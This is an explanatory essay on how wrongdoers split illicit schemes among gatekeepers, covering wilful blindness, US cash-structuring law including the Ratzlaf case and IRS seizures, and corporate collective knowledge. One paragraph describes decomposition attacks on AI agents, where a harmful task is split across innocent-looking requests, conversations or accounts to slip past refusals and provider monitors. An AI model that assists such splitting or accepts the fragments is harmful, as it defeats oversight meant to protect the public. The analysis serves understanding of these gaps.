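# Dividing an illicit scheme among intermediaries so that none sees the whole

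## How dividing a scheme defeats the people who screen it

A gatekeeper is an intermediary whose service a wrongdoer needs and who must, by law or under its own rules, refuse or report unlawful use of that service. Banks are gatekeepers for anyone who wants to move a large sum of money, and lawyers are gatekeepers for anyone who needs a company formed, a contract drafted or an opinion signed. AI systems that carry out tasks for users have recently become gatekeepers too, because their developers train them to refuse harmful work.

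An organiser who knows the whole of an illicit scheme can get it past gatekeepers by showing each of them only a fragment. This is quieter than lying to a gatekeeper, paying a bribe or finding one who does not care. Suppose an official who has taken bribes wants to buy a house abroad. One bank takes a modest deposit, a law firm registers a company, another bank receives a transfer from that company, and a second law firm closes the purchase. Each of the four has probably done much the same for honest clients that week. The official could get the house even though all four could truthfully say that they saw nothing wrong.

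### Why states enlist private gatekeepers

The standard account of why states do not leave screening to the police comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither plan misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but who might have prevented it. He singled out those who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Liability turns them into what he called "de facto cops on the beat". This appeals to states because they cannot watch every embezzler, but they can put pressure on the much smaller number of banks that embezzlers have to use.

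Kraakman thought the strategy sound only under four conditions, which a post on LSE's blog about internet companies restates. Regular enforcement must fail to deter the conduct, and the intermediaries must have no private incentive to control it. They must also be well placed to control it whatever alternatives exist, and securing their cooperation must cost a reasonable amount. Dividing a scheme undermines the last two conditions. A bank can still close an account, but it no longer knows whose account to close, and finding out means examining many honest customers.

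Scholars of corporate fraud often use "gatekeeper" more narrowly than Kraakman does. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, defines gatekeepers as "reputational intermediaries", professionals such as auditors who stake their reputations when they vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, adopts Coffee's definition but notes that Kraakman and many others define the term more broadly. A study of divided schemes needs the broader definition because a bank does not vouch for anything when it accepts a cash deposit.

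Much of this literature attributes gatekeepers' failures to their incentives. Coffee argues that the expected losses from going along with managers' misbehaviour fell during the 1990s while the expected gains rose. Partnoy adds that a gatekeeper may rationally give up its reputation, like any other asset, if it gets enough in return. In *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, Laby (2006) puts more weight on unconscious bias, and argues that lawyers make worse gatekeepers than auditors because a lawyer's job is to promote the client's ends, while an auditor should be independent of the client.

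These explanations concern someone who could have seen the problem but had reasons not to look hard. Division also works on a gatekeeper who has no such reasons and would have refused at once if shown the whole scheme. In practice the two kinds of failure occur together. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. Someone who earns a fee for one fragment of a scheme has little reason to ask about the rest.

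Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* comes closer to the problem. He observed that earlier theory assumed either a single gatekeeper on each transaction or several who could each stop a fraud alone. Business transactions commonly involve several gatekeepers who depend on one another to deter fraud. Tuch traced gaps in US securities law to this fragmentation and proposed reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

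Coffee (2003), in *The Attorney as Gatekeeper*, considers two objections to making lawyers gatekeepers, that the role conflicts with their loyalty to clients and that it will make clients less candid, leaving lawyers less able to keep them within the law. He replies that securities lawyers can do a limited version of the job without discouraging useful conversations, and would probably gain influence over their clients. For divided schemes the worry about candour seems more serious, because a client who tells each lawyer as little as possible is already doing part of what an organiser does. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where adding it to the direct liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would, which is very hard to show.

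### Rules that count and duties that turn on knowledge

Some rules require a gatekeeper to act when a number passes a threshold. A US bank, for example, must report a cash transaction above $10,000, regardless of who the customer is or what the teller thinks. Such a rule is easy to follow and audit, but it is also easy to avoid by staying below the threshold. The law therefore separately punishes structuring, which is dividing cash transactions so that none triggers a report.

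Other duties depend on what the gatekeeper knows or suspects. A lawyer may not knowingly help a client commit fraud, however small the sum, and a bank that suspects money laundering may have to report it even if no single payment is large. A divided scheme defeats these duties by keeping the gatekeeper ignorant rather than by keeping the amounts low, so much depends on what the law counts as knowledge.

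Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. The leading American statement of the test comes from a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had agreed to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, which carried no US patent markings there, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell him where the design came from. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

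The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), held that the jury had enough evidence to find Pentalpha wilfully blind. The test has two parts:

1. The defendant personally believes it highly probable that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is failing to know of a risk one should have known about. It rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability and indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. It cited *Spurr v. United States*, an 1899 case about a bank officer who certified cheques drawn on insufficient funds. The Court had said in that case that an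 officer who purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money would be acting wilfully.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, answered that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that people who are wilfully blind are always as guilty as those who know. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is no better than one who knowingly arranges the perjury, and suggested that the answer may depend on the reason for staying blind. That question matters for gatekeepers, because some have respectable reasons, such as confidentiality, for not asking everything.

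Pentalpha's lawyer was a gatekeeper who saw only part of the scheme. He searched for patents covering a design whose origin Pentalpha had hidden from him, and his letter gave the company cover. The Court could see no motive for hiding the origin except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". It held the concealment against Pentalpha and did not fault the lawyer. Most gatekeepers in a well-divided scheme are in the same position. They do not think a crime is highly probable, and they have not avoided learning of one. A negligence standard might reach them, but only if a careful person would have inferred the scheme from the part they saw or asked the question that exposed it.

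### Where an organiser can divide the work

The simplest way to divide a scheme is over time. One customer brings one gatekeeper a series of small requests on different days, and the scheme passes if the gatekeeper judges each request by itself. A scheme divided this way is also the easiest to piece together, because every request is in the same file under the same name.

An organiser can instead spread the fragments among people or accounts at one institution, using relatives, employees or companies formed for the purpose. The institution now holds all the evidence, but in separate files that look unrelated. Before it can add up the fragments, it has to link them by establishing that they belong to the same scheme. Knowledge of the fragments may also be divided among its staff. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can treat an organisation as knowing the sum of what its employees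 know, even if no single employee knew enough.

A scheme is hardest to piece together when it is divided among institutions, because no gatekeeper holds all the evidence. To link the parts, two or more institutions must share records, which confidentiality duties, commercial rivalry and national borders can all hinder.

An organiser can combine these methods, but every extra account or helper takes money and time, and any helper might talk. The fragments also have to come together again at some point, if only in the organiser's own hands, and reuniting them can leave traces.

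The same divisions exist for AI. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, ordinarily sees only one conversation. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that a model would accept as innocent, and may spread them over several conversations or accounts. A clerk might recognize a customer from last week, but an agent in a new conversation usually can't remember earlier ones unless someone has built it a memory. The provider, the company that runs the model, can see all its own users' traffic and can run a monitor, a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse. But nobody sees the traffic of all providers, and models that people download and run on their own computers need not send traffic to any provider.

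### What twelve weak clues are worth

A small calculation shows how much an organiser gains by dividing a scheme, and how much a gatekeeper could win back by reassembling it. It uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds that a customer is part of a scheme before anyone looks at the evidence. Each LR, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a fragment is if the customer is part of a scheme than if the customer is innocent. A fragment with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

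Suppose that 1 customer in 10,000 is running a scheme, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that the scheme consists of twelve independent fragments, each twice as likely to appear if the customer is running a scheme as if the customer is innocent. A gatekeeper who sees one fragment should put the odds at 2 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.02%, which no bank would close an account over and no court would call high. A gatekeeper who sees all twelve should double the prior odds twelve times, to 4,096 to 9,999, a probability of about 29%.

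| Evidence in one file | Combined ratio | Probability of a scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One fragment | 2 | 0.02% |
| Four fragments | 16 | 0.16% |
| All twelve fragments | 4,096 | 29% |
| All twelve, plus six innocent ones linked by mistake | 64 | 0.6% |

The second row shows what each of three institutions would have if the organiser split the twelve fragments evenly among them. None would be close to having a reason to act, though together they would hold everything in the third row.

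Even at 29%, a gatekeeper who closed every such account would be wrong about seven times in ten. A feature has a ratio of 2 if, for example, the organiser always shows it and an innocent customer shows it half the time. About 1 innocent customer in 4,096 will then show all twelve features by chance, which makes between two and three innocent customers for every organiser. The figure might justify a closer look, but it would take fourteen such fragments to make a scheme more likely than not.

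Pooling evidence helps only if the gatekeeper links records accurately. In the last row, the gatekeeper has found all twelve true fragments but has also included six records that belong to somebody else, perhaps a salary payment or a school fee, each half as likely under a scheme as under innocence. Each halving cancels one doubling, so six doublings remain and the probability falls from 29% to about 0.6%. Mistakes in the other direction are worse for honest customers. If the gatekeeper takes one slightly odd record from each of twelve unrelated people and files them together, the same arithmetic gives a 29% chance of a scheme that does not exist.

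A capable organiser will also try to lower the ratios. If each fragment is only 1.1 times as likely under a scheme, all twelve together multiply the odds by about 3, and the probability is still only about 0.03%. A gatekeeper would need 88 such fragments to match the twelve in the example.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fragments are independent given the customer's guilt or innocence, so that seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the next. Real fragments seldom meet this condition. A market trader who pays in cash this week will pay in cash next week for the same innocent reason, so the twelfth deposit adds almost no evidence to the first. In the extreme case, twelve such fragments provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of guilt is 0.02% rather than the 29% the formula gives.

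Dependence between purchases can also hide a scheme. Two purchases may each be ordinary, with a likelihood ratio of 1, yet have hardly any innocent use in combination. A gatekeeper who scores them separately and multiplies the ratios gets 1 and misses the scheme, even if both records are correctly linked in the same file.

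## Cash split among banks: Ratzlaf and the law against structuring

US banks report cash transactions above $10,000 under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the US Treasury set the amount. Congress passed the Act because criminals were making more use of banks, but a report does not imply wrongdoing. A restaurant depositing a good weekend's takings may trigger one. To apply the threshold, a bank adds up all the cash that comes in, or all that goes out, for one person in one business day, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025). Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore count as $11,000. The same deposits made on consecutive days, or at two different banks, do not trigger a report.

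Only the bank has to report. The Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers too, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but the Treasury chose not to. For sixteen years, no provision explicitly addressed whether a customer who kept every transaction below $10,000 had broken the law.

### Why Congress turned to the customer

Prosecutors at first relied on two general criminal statutes. One forbids concealing a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme, and the other forbids wilfully causing someone else to do what would be a crime to do oneself. They argued that a customer who split up his cash had caused the bank not to report it.

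A federal appeals court accepted the theory in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). The defendant had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some twenty-one cashier's cheques (cheques a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000, under several names, some of them false. He argued that he could not have concealed anything because he had no duty to report. The court upheld his conviction because he knew the banks had that duty and had deliberately kept them from reporting.

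Other appeals decisions in 1985 and 1986 reached the opposite result. Some judges held that the law imposed no duty on customers not to split transactions, and others would punish only limited forms of splitting. The theory that the customer caused a bank to leave out a required report is weakest when the customer uses several banks, because a bank that takes in $9,000 has nothing to report.

Congress outlawed structuring in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, describes the new offence as a response to the laundering of drug money through divided cash purchases, which several appeals courts had not considered a crime. The Act forbade causing a bank to omit a report or file a false one in order to evade the reporting requirement. It separately forbade structuring a transaction "with one or more domestic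 financial institutions", or helping someone else to do so.

The Senate committee's report said that structuring would be an offence whether or not any single transaction was reportable. It gave the example of a person who converts $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's cheques at two banks to keep either bank from filing a report. Someone who did the same for another reason would commit no offence. Neither would someone who split $2,000 into four parts, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have been reportable.

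### What the banks saw of Ratzlaf's debt

On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in the High Sierra Casino in Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back on the due date with $100,000 in cash in a shopping bag and said he did not want a written report of the payment. An official told him that the casino had to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but that it could take a cashier's cheque for the full amount without reporting anything. The casino then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

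The banks also had to report cash. Ratzlaf and his wife went from one to the next, buying cashier's cheques for $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks they asked for two cheques, one for each of them, but cancelled the purchase when the bank said it would have to file a report. Ratzlaf went back to the casino with eight cheques, worth $76,000 in total. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques, and within a week he and his wife bought another five.

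A bank that sold one of the eight cheques saw a customer buy it with $9,500 in cash. The sum was below the $10,000 reporting threshold, so the bank did not have to report it. A teller might have noticed how close the sum was to the threshold, but people also use cashier's cheques to buy cars and pay deposits on houses. Nothing about the purchase revealed the other seven, and the bank could not have found them in its own records.

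The Ratzlafs revealed their intent only at the banks where they tried to buy two cheques. The cheques, at $9,500 each, would have come to $19,000, and these banks refused to sell them without filing a report. The couple walked out as soon as they heard this. Within a few minutes, the tellers had good evidence that the couple knew of the reporting rule and wanted to avoid it. But these banks had sold nothing, so they had no cash transaction to report.

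The casino saw nearly the whole scheme. It knew how much Ratzlaf owed, had seen his cash, had heard him object to a report, and received the cheques from the different banks. It also wanted to be paid. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who had gone round the banks with him.

The government never alleged that the cash came from crime. In its brief to the Supreme Court, it said Ratzlaf had repeatedly failed to declare gambling income on his tax returns, but it had not prosecuted him for that.

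### Whether he had to know that structuring was a crime

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to keep the banks from reporting it. His defence rested on the penalty clause, which applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. The trial judge had told the jury that a conviction required proof that he knew of the banks' reporting duty and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was unlawful. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in January 1994 by five votes to four.

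Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion began with the text of the structuring provision, which already required a purpose of evading the reports. "Willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" in neighbouring reporting provisions to require a purpose to disobey the law. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew it was illegal to avoid the report.

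The government replied that people do not innocently split cash to avoid a report, so that purpose was bad enough in itself. Ginsburg answered that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might bank $9,500 twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week because she thinks fewer reports will mean less risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court had accepted a similar manoeuvre in 1873, when it said that a man could lawfully avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more by paying with two cheques for $10.

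Justice Blackmun, dissenting, relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. In his view, "willfully" normally means that a person knows what he is doing, and anyone who splits cash to defeat a report he knows about meets that standard. Ten federal appeals courts had read the provision this way, and only one had disagreed. Blackmun added that a person who splits cash for this purpose cannot complain of a lack of warning, since he must already know that the law regulates cash. He thought the tax comparison failed because people are expected to arrange their affairs around tax thresholds, whereas evading a cash report deprives the government of the information the report is meant to provide.

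He was less convincing about the shopkeeper. He doubted that the offence would cover her if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. But in Ginsburg's example she made them to avoid reports, and the government had conceded at oral argument that it could prosecute her unless she had a special exemption.

The justices also disagreed about the ruling's practical effect. Blackmun predicted that prosecution would become difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct, as they already did in other reporting cases. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because their agents had not gathered evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. These results support Blackmun's prediction only in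 part, because the agents had built those cases under the old standard and had no reason to look for such evidence.

There was little time to see how Ratzlaf would affect new investigations, because Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence with effect from 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, but not that he knew structuring was a crime.

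### An offence that needs no bank to see the whole

The structuring offence depends on the defendant's intent, not on what any bank saw. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant divided the cash, knew that banks report large cash transactions, and intended to prevent a report. The banks' ignorance of the scheme is no defence and may even help the prosecution, since the defendant arranged the transactions to keep them from seeing it.

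FinCEN's definition covers a person acting alone or with others, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, with transactions of any amount. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Because the offence includes assisting, relatives, employees or friends who carry the cash can also be guilty if they share the purpose. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

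The offence does not require the money to come from a crime. A greengrocer who splits up legal earnings to avoid bank reporting commits the same offence as a drug dealer who splits up drug money. Prosecutors therefore do not have to trace the cash to a particular crime, which is the hardest part of a laundering case. The IRS, the US tax agency, interpreted the law as letting the government seize structured money even if it came from a legal source.

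The government relies largely on suspicious activity reports to detect structuring. A bank must file one on a transaction involving at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to evade a cash report. The duty covers attempted transactions, so a bank today would probably file a suspicious activity report if a couple cancelled the purchase of two $9,500 cheques after hearing about a cash report. Banks generally have 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if they cannot identify a suspect.

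These reports all go to the Treasury, where officials can compare reports from different banks even if the banks never share data. Teams of federal, state and local officers started most of the structuring investigations that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Some teams chose their targets by going through the banks' reports.

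### Whose money the government seized

The government could also take the money without convicting anyone. In a civil forfeiture case, it sues the property instead of the owner. Agents need only show a judge probable cause to seize an account, and to keep the money the government must prove that a violation more likely than not occurred.

TIGTA wanted to know whom IRS criminal investigators had used this power against. It drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in which agents had seized assets by civil process in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly for structuring. The auditors were left with 278 after excluding five that did not belong in the sample and 23 in which they could not establish where the money came from.

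| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share of the 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or involved in another crime | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful source, but with tax violations | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful source, and no other violation found | 231 | 83% |

The government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases in the last row, or about $74,000 a case. Of the 252 cases with a lawful source, 210 involved businesses. Many of these were shops, restaurants, petrol stations and other firms that handle a lot of cash, so the typical target had come to resemble Justice Ginsburg's shopkeeper.

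The table does not show that most people who structure cash are otherwise honest. The sample contained only cases in which structuring was the main ground for the seizure, and agents who could prove drug dealing might have used a different law. "Lawful" means only that the auditors found no evidence of crime in the case files. They thought the deposit patterns in many files might indicate tax avoidance, but the investigators had generally not referred the cases to the agency's own tax examiners, so some owners may have been hiding income that nobody looked for.

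Many had also committed the offence as Congress defined it. In the 229 interviews that the auditors could read, 141 owners knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted that they had deliberately kept theirs below $10,000. The programme was often right about who had structured transactions, but it was much worse at finding the criminal enterprises it existed to disrupt.

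It also caught people who had probably not structured at all. In 59 of the interviews the owner did not know that any form was required, and without that knowledge there is no offence. Others had ordinary reasons for the size of their deposits, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could carry, or having withdrawn cash to buy stock. In 54 cases the auditors thought the explanation reasonable, and in 43 of those they found no sign that the investigators had considered it.

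The errors arose because agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions before a seizure. The auditors could examine the grounds for seizure in 235 investigations. Agents had listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of these, and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash will regularly produce the same pattern.

Much stronger evidence of purpose could come from bank staff, who might remember a customer taking back some of the cash to get below $10,000. Agents cited interviews with bank staff in 40% of the 235 investigations. But in 29% of the files, the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid a report. Only six files contained an interview with the owner from before the seizure, partly because a warning would give the owner time to move the money.

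Courts did little to correct these mistakes because owners rarely took their cases to judgment. Only one of the 252 people and businesses with lawful money did, and she won because the government had filed its complaint too late. Police forces and other agencies that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the forfeited proceeds, which gave them a reason to prefer quick seizures to long investigations.

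The tax agency objected that the law did not require the money to come from an illegal source and that the audit was wrong to distinguish between legal and illegal sources. That was a fair reading of the statute. TIGTA answered that the agency's own manual described seizure as a tool against criminal enterprises.

By then the agency had changed its policy. In October 2014 it stopped seizing structured money that came from lawful sources unless the circumstances were exceptional, and the number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2016 it began sending former owners letters, about 1,861 in all, to tell them how to ask for their money back.

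The U.S. Congress turned this policy into law in the *Taxpayer First Act* (2019). Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* reports that the IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can then demand a hearing within another 30 days on whether there was probable cause. The Institute for Justice (2019), which had represented owners in such cases, says that owners previously waited months or years to see a judge.

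The Act did not change the offence. A shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid reports can still go to prison, although the tax agency can no longer take her money for that reason alone.

### The rules in late 2026

The threshold for a cash report is still $10,000, but $10,000 in 1970 was worth nearly $80,000 in 2025 money, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). Because of this inflation, a rule written for very large sums now applies to many ordinary ones.

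In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued guidance on the problem that had recurred in the seizures. Under the guidance, one or more transactions near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade a cash report. A bank also does not have to record why it decided not to file. The agencies describe the guidance as a clarification that changes no legal duty, but it should make cautious banks less likely to report a shop merely for the size of its deposits.

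It also helps a careful organiser. A bank now knows that it need not report the sale of, say, a single $9,500 cheque if the customer says nothing revealing. Each of the eight banks that sold Ratzlaf a cheque could make the same sale today and, in good faith, not report it.

Congress is considering higher thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which a committee sent to the full House in March, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, and adjust both for inflation every five years. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the American Bankers Association and 52 state associations support this bill and a similar one in the Senate. The office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk, predicts in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold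 Modernization Act* (2026) that the changes would cut banks' compliance burden by 60% to 80%.

Honest businesses would benefit, since a shop that banks $12,000 a week would no longer trigger reports. But an organiser could also split cash into fewer pieces. Ratzlaf could have divided his $76,000 into three cheques under $30,000 instead of eight under $10,000. The change to suspicious activity reports may matter more. If he had bought the same eight cheques under the proposed rules, each would have fallen below the new $10,000 minimum, and a bank that sold him only one would not have had to report it, even if the teller had guessed what he was doing.

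In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the department was considering higher thresholds combined with credit for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. That would help an established shop more than a new customer depositing cash, though an organiser could still use people who have banked at the same branch for years.

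FinCEN has lowered the threshold in a few places. An order it renewed in September 2026, aimed at Mexican drug cartels, requires currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027. FinCEN has also encouraged these businesses to file suspicious activity reports on customers who seem to be splitting their cash to stay below $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

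## What a bank knows when each employee knows a part: Bank of New England

Each bank that sold Ratzlaf a cheque saw only one purchase. A few years earlier, a single branch of the Bank of New England in Boston had all the evidence about one customer's cash withdrawals but did not report them. Prosecutors charged the bank itself, and its appeal, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), became the best-known American authority for the doctrine of collective knowledge.

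### What the branch knew about McDonough

In 1983 and 1984 James McDonough repeatedly handed several cheques, each for less than $10,000, to one teller at the bank's Prudential branch and left with a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The indictment put his unreported withdrawals at $817,200, according to Time's *My, What a Friendly Customer*. McDonough was a convicted loan shark and bookmaker who brought the staff wine at Christmas. The authorities also said that on four occasions he had given a head teller an envelope containing $100.

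The bank argued, in part, that it had made a mistake. The Treasury's regulation required a report on "a transaction" above $10,000 and did not mention customers who used several cheques at once. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court, ruled that a cash withdrawal above $10,000 had to be reported no matter how many cheques the customer used.

Every branch manager and head teller had also received a memo in May 1983 with instructions to report multiple transactions that totaled more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual and the back of the reporting form contained similar instructions. A bank auditor had discussed reporting such transactions with the two head tellers, Orlandella and Murphy, who both knew how McDonough withdrew his money.

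A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she had learned from Murphy that the withdrawals were reportable. She also said that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of trying to avoid reports. After an internal investigation, the bank concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known that something strange was going on.

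On 7 August 1984 the bank learned that McDonough was under investigation, and officers told it that his withdrawals were reportable. It still had time to report the last one, made on 31 July, within the 15-day deadline. It made no effort to report any of them until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena.

Prosecutors also charged McDonough and two employees. The jury acquitted all three but convicted the bank of 31 felonies. A single failure to report was then a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $1,000, but it became a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000 if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The bank argued that the whole pattern should count as one felony. The First Circuit counted each missing report separately, which put the maximum at $15.5 million, though the actual fine was far lower. *Bank of New England Fined for Violations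 of Bank Secrecy Act* (Zagaris, 1988) reports that the bank also paid a civil penalty of $31,000 for the 31 missing reports.

### Knowing the rule and wilfully breaking it

To convict the bank, the jury had to find that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and wilfully failed to comply. The trial judge described two ways of proving each element.

The bank was treated as knowing whatever any one employee had learned on the job. The jury could also combine what different employees knew, because "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

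The jury could find the bank's failure to file a report wilful if one employee had wilfully failed to file it, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. On indifference, the judge told the jury to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they followed it and responded to what it learned. She did not say that the jury could find wilfulness by combining several employees' innocent states of mind.

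The bank objected that the instruction on knowledge let the jury convict it for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that companies divide their operations into small parts, and that a company's knowledge is the sum of what the people handling those parts know. It said the instruction was both proper and necessary for a bank organised this way.

The evidence hardly called for the doctrine. On Wong's account, Murphy knew about the withdrawals, knew the rule and chose not to file. Under the ordinary rule (respondeat superior), a company is guilty if one employee commits the crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Later accounts make the doctrine look more necessary than it was. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, describes several tellers cashing the cheques while a different employee knows the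 rule. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a recent essay by a University of Chicago law student, also describes several tellers handling each visit. According to the court's opinion, one teller paid out one sum on each visit, and the head tellers knew both the facts and the rule.

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, stress that the First Circuit relied on Murphy's conduct when it considered intent. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling who welcome limits on corporate liability, and they leave out half the court's reasoning. The court also held that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. Since the jury convicted no employee, it may well have relied on that failure.

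### Why courts add up what employees know

Without some such doctrine, a company could divide a scheme among its own staff so that none of them saw the whole, as an organiser does with outside gatekeepers. Judges raised this concern in two of the decisions that Nyquist and colleagues cite. In 1986 one federal appeals court said that a tax preparer could otherwise escape prosecution for perjury by having an innocent employee sign the false returns. In 2003 another rejected a rule that a single employee must have all the guilty knowledge. It feared that under such a rule government contractors would set up separate offices whose staff only signed certificates.

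Information scatters in a large company without anyone planning it. Diamantis argues that respondeat superior gives companies a reason to leave it scattered, since better communication makes it more likely that one employee will know enough to get the company convicted. He imagines a gas pipeline that explodes because its operator ignored minimum safety standards. Office staff knew the standards and field staff knew how the company ran the line, but nobody knew both. The company would escape a charge of knowingly breaking the standards even if an executive had deliberately cut off contact between the two groups. Wilful blindness would probably not apply, because the executive kept other people ignorant, not herself.

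### Guilt that no employee had

The objection is that combining what innocent employees know can make a company appear to have knowingly committed a crime. In an example from Nyquist and colleagues, one employee certifies to the government that a contractor has no conflict of interest, while another knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, and if a court combines what the two employees know, the company had the facts that showed it was false, even though neither employee lied. Elliott describes a tax firm that files a false return while the one employee who knows the truth is at home sick. These firms may have been careless, but carelessness is not supposed to be enough for a crime that requires knowledge.

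There is also a practical objection. One federal court, which Diamantis quotes, thought that treating a company as knowing everything its employees know, down to the newest recruit, would probably paralyse it.

Later courts have kept the doctrine narrow, mostly by refusing to combine employees' intent. In 1990 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has its employees' combined knowledge but held that specific intent "cannot be aggregated similarly". Massachusetts courts also combine knowledge but not intent or recklessness. In 2022 an appeals court there relied on employees' combined knowledge to find probable cause that a company had knowingly broken a labour-trafficking law.

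The federal appeals court in Washington went further in 2010, in a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. It refused to let a plaintiff prove a company's knowledge by combining innocent facts known to different officials who might never have had contact. But it said a company could be liable for deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if its structure had kept it from learning that its claims were false.

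The prosecution of the Californian utility PG&E over pipeline safety at first seemed to widen the doctrine. In 2015 the judge let the indictment stand although a prosecutor had told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. But at trial the judge told the jury that it could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted the doctrine, while Diamantis finds most of them unfriendly to it. The decisions above fit Diamantis's reading better, at least where a crime requires intent.

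Federal prosecutors have also become less interested in the collective-knowledge doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than collective knowledge. In December he said that the department generally did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge spread across an organisation, though he allowed for exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues expect this to change little, because courts had already limited the doctrine so much. They still advise companies to avoid appearing to exploit internal divisions, since prosecutors may treat that as intentional.

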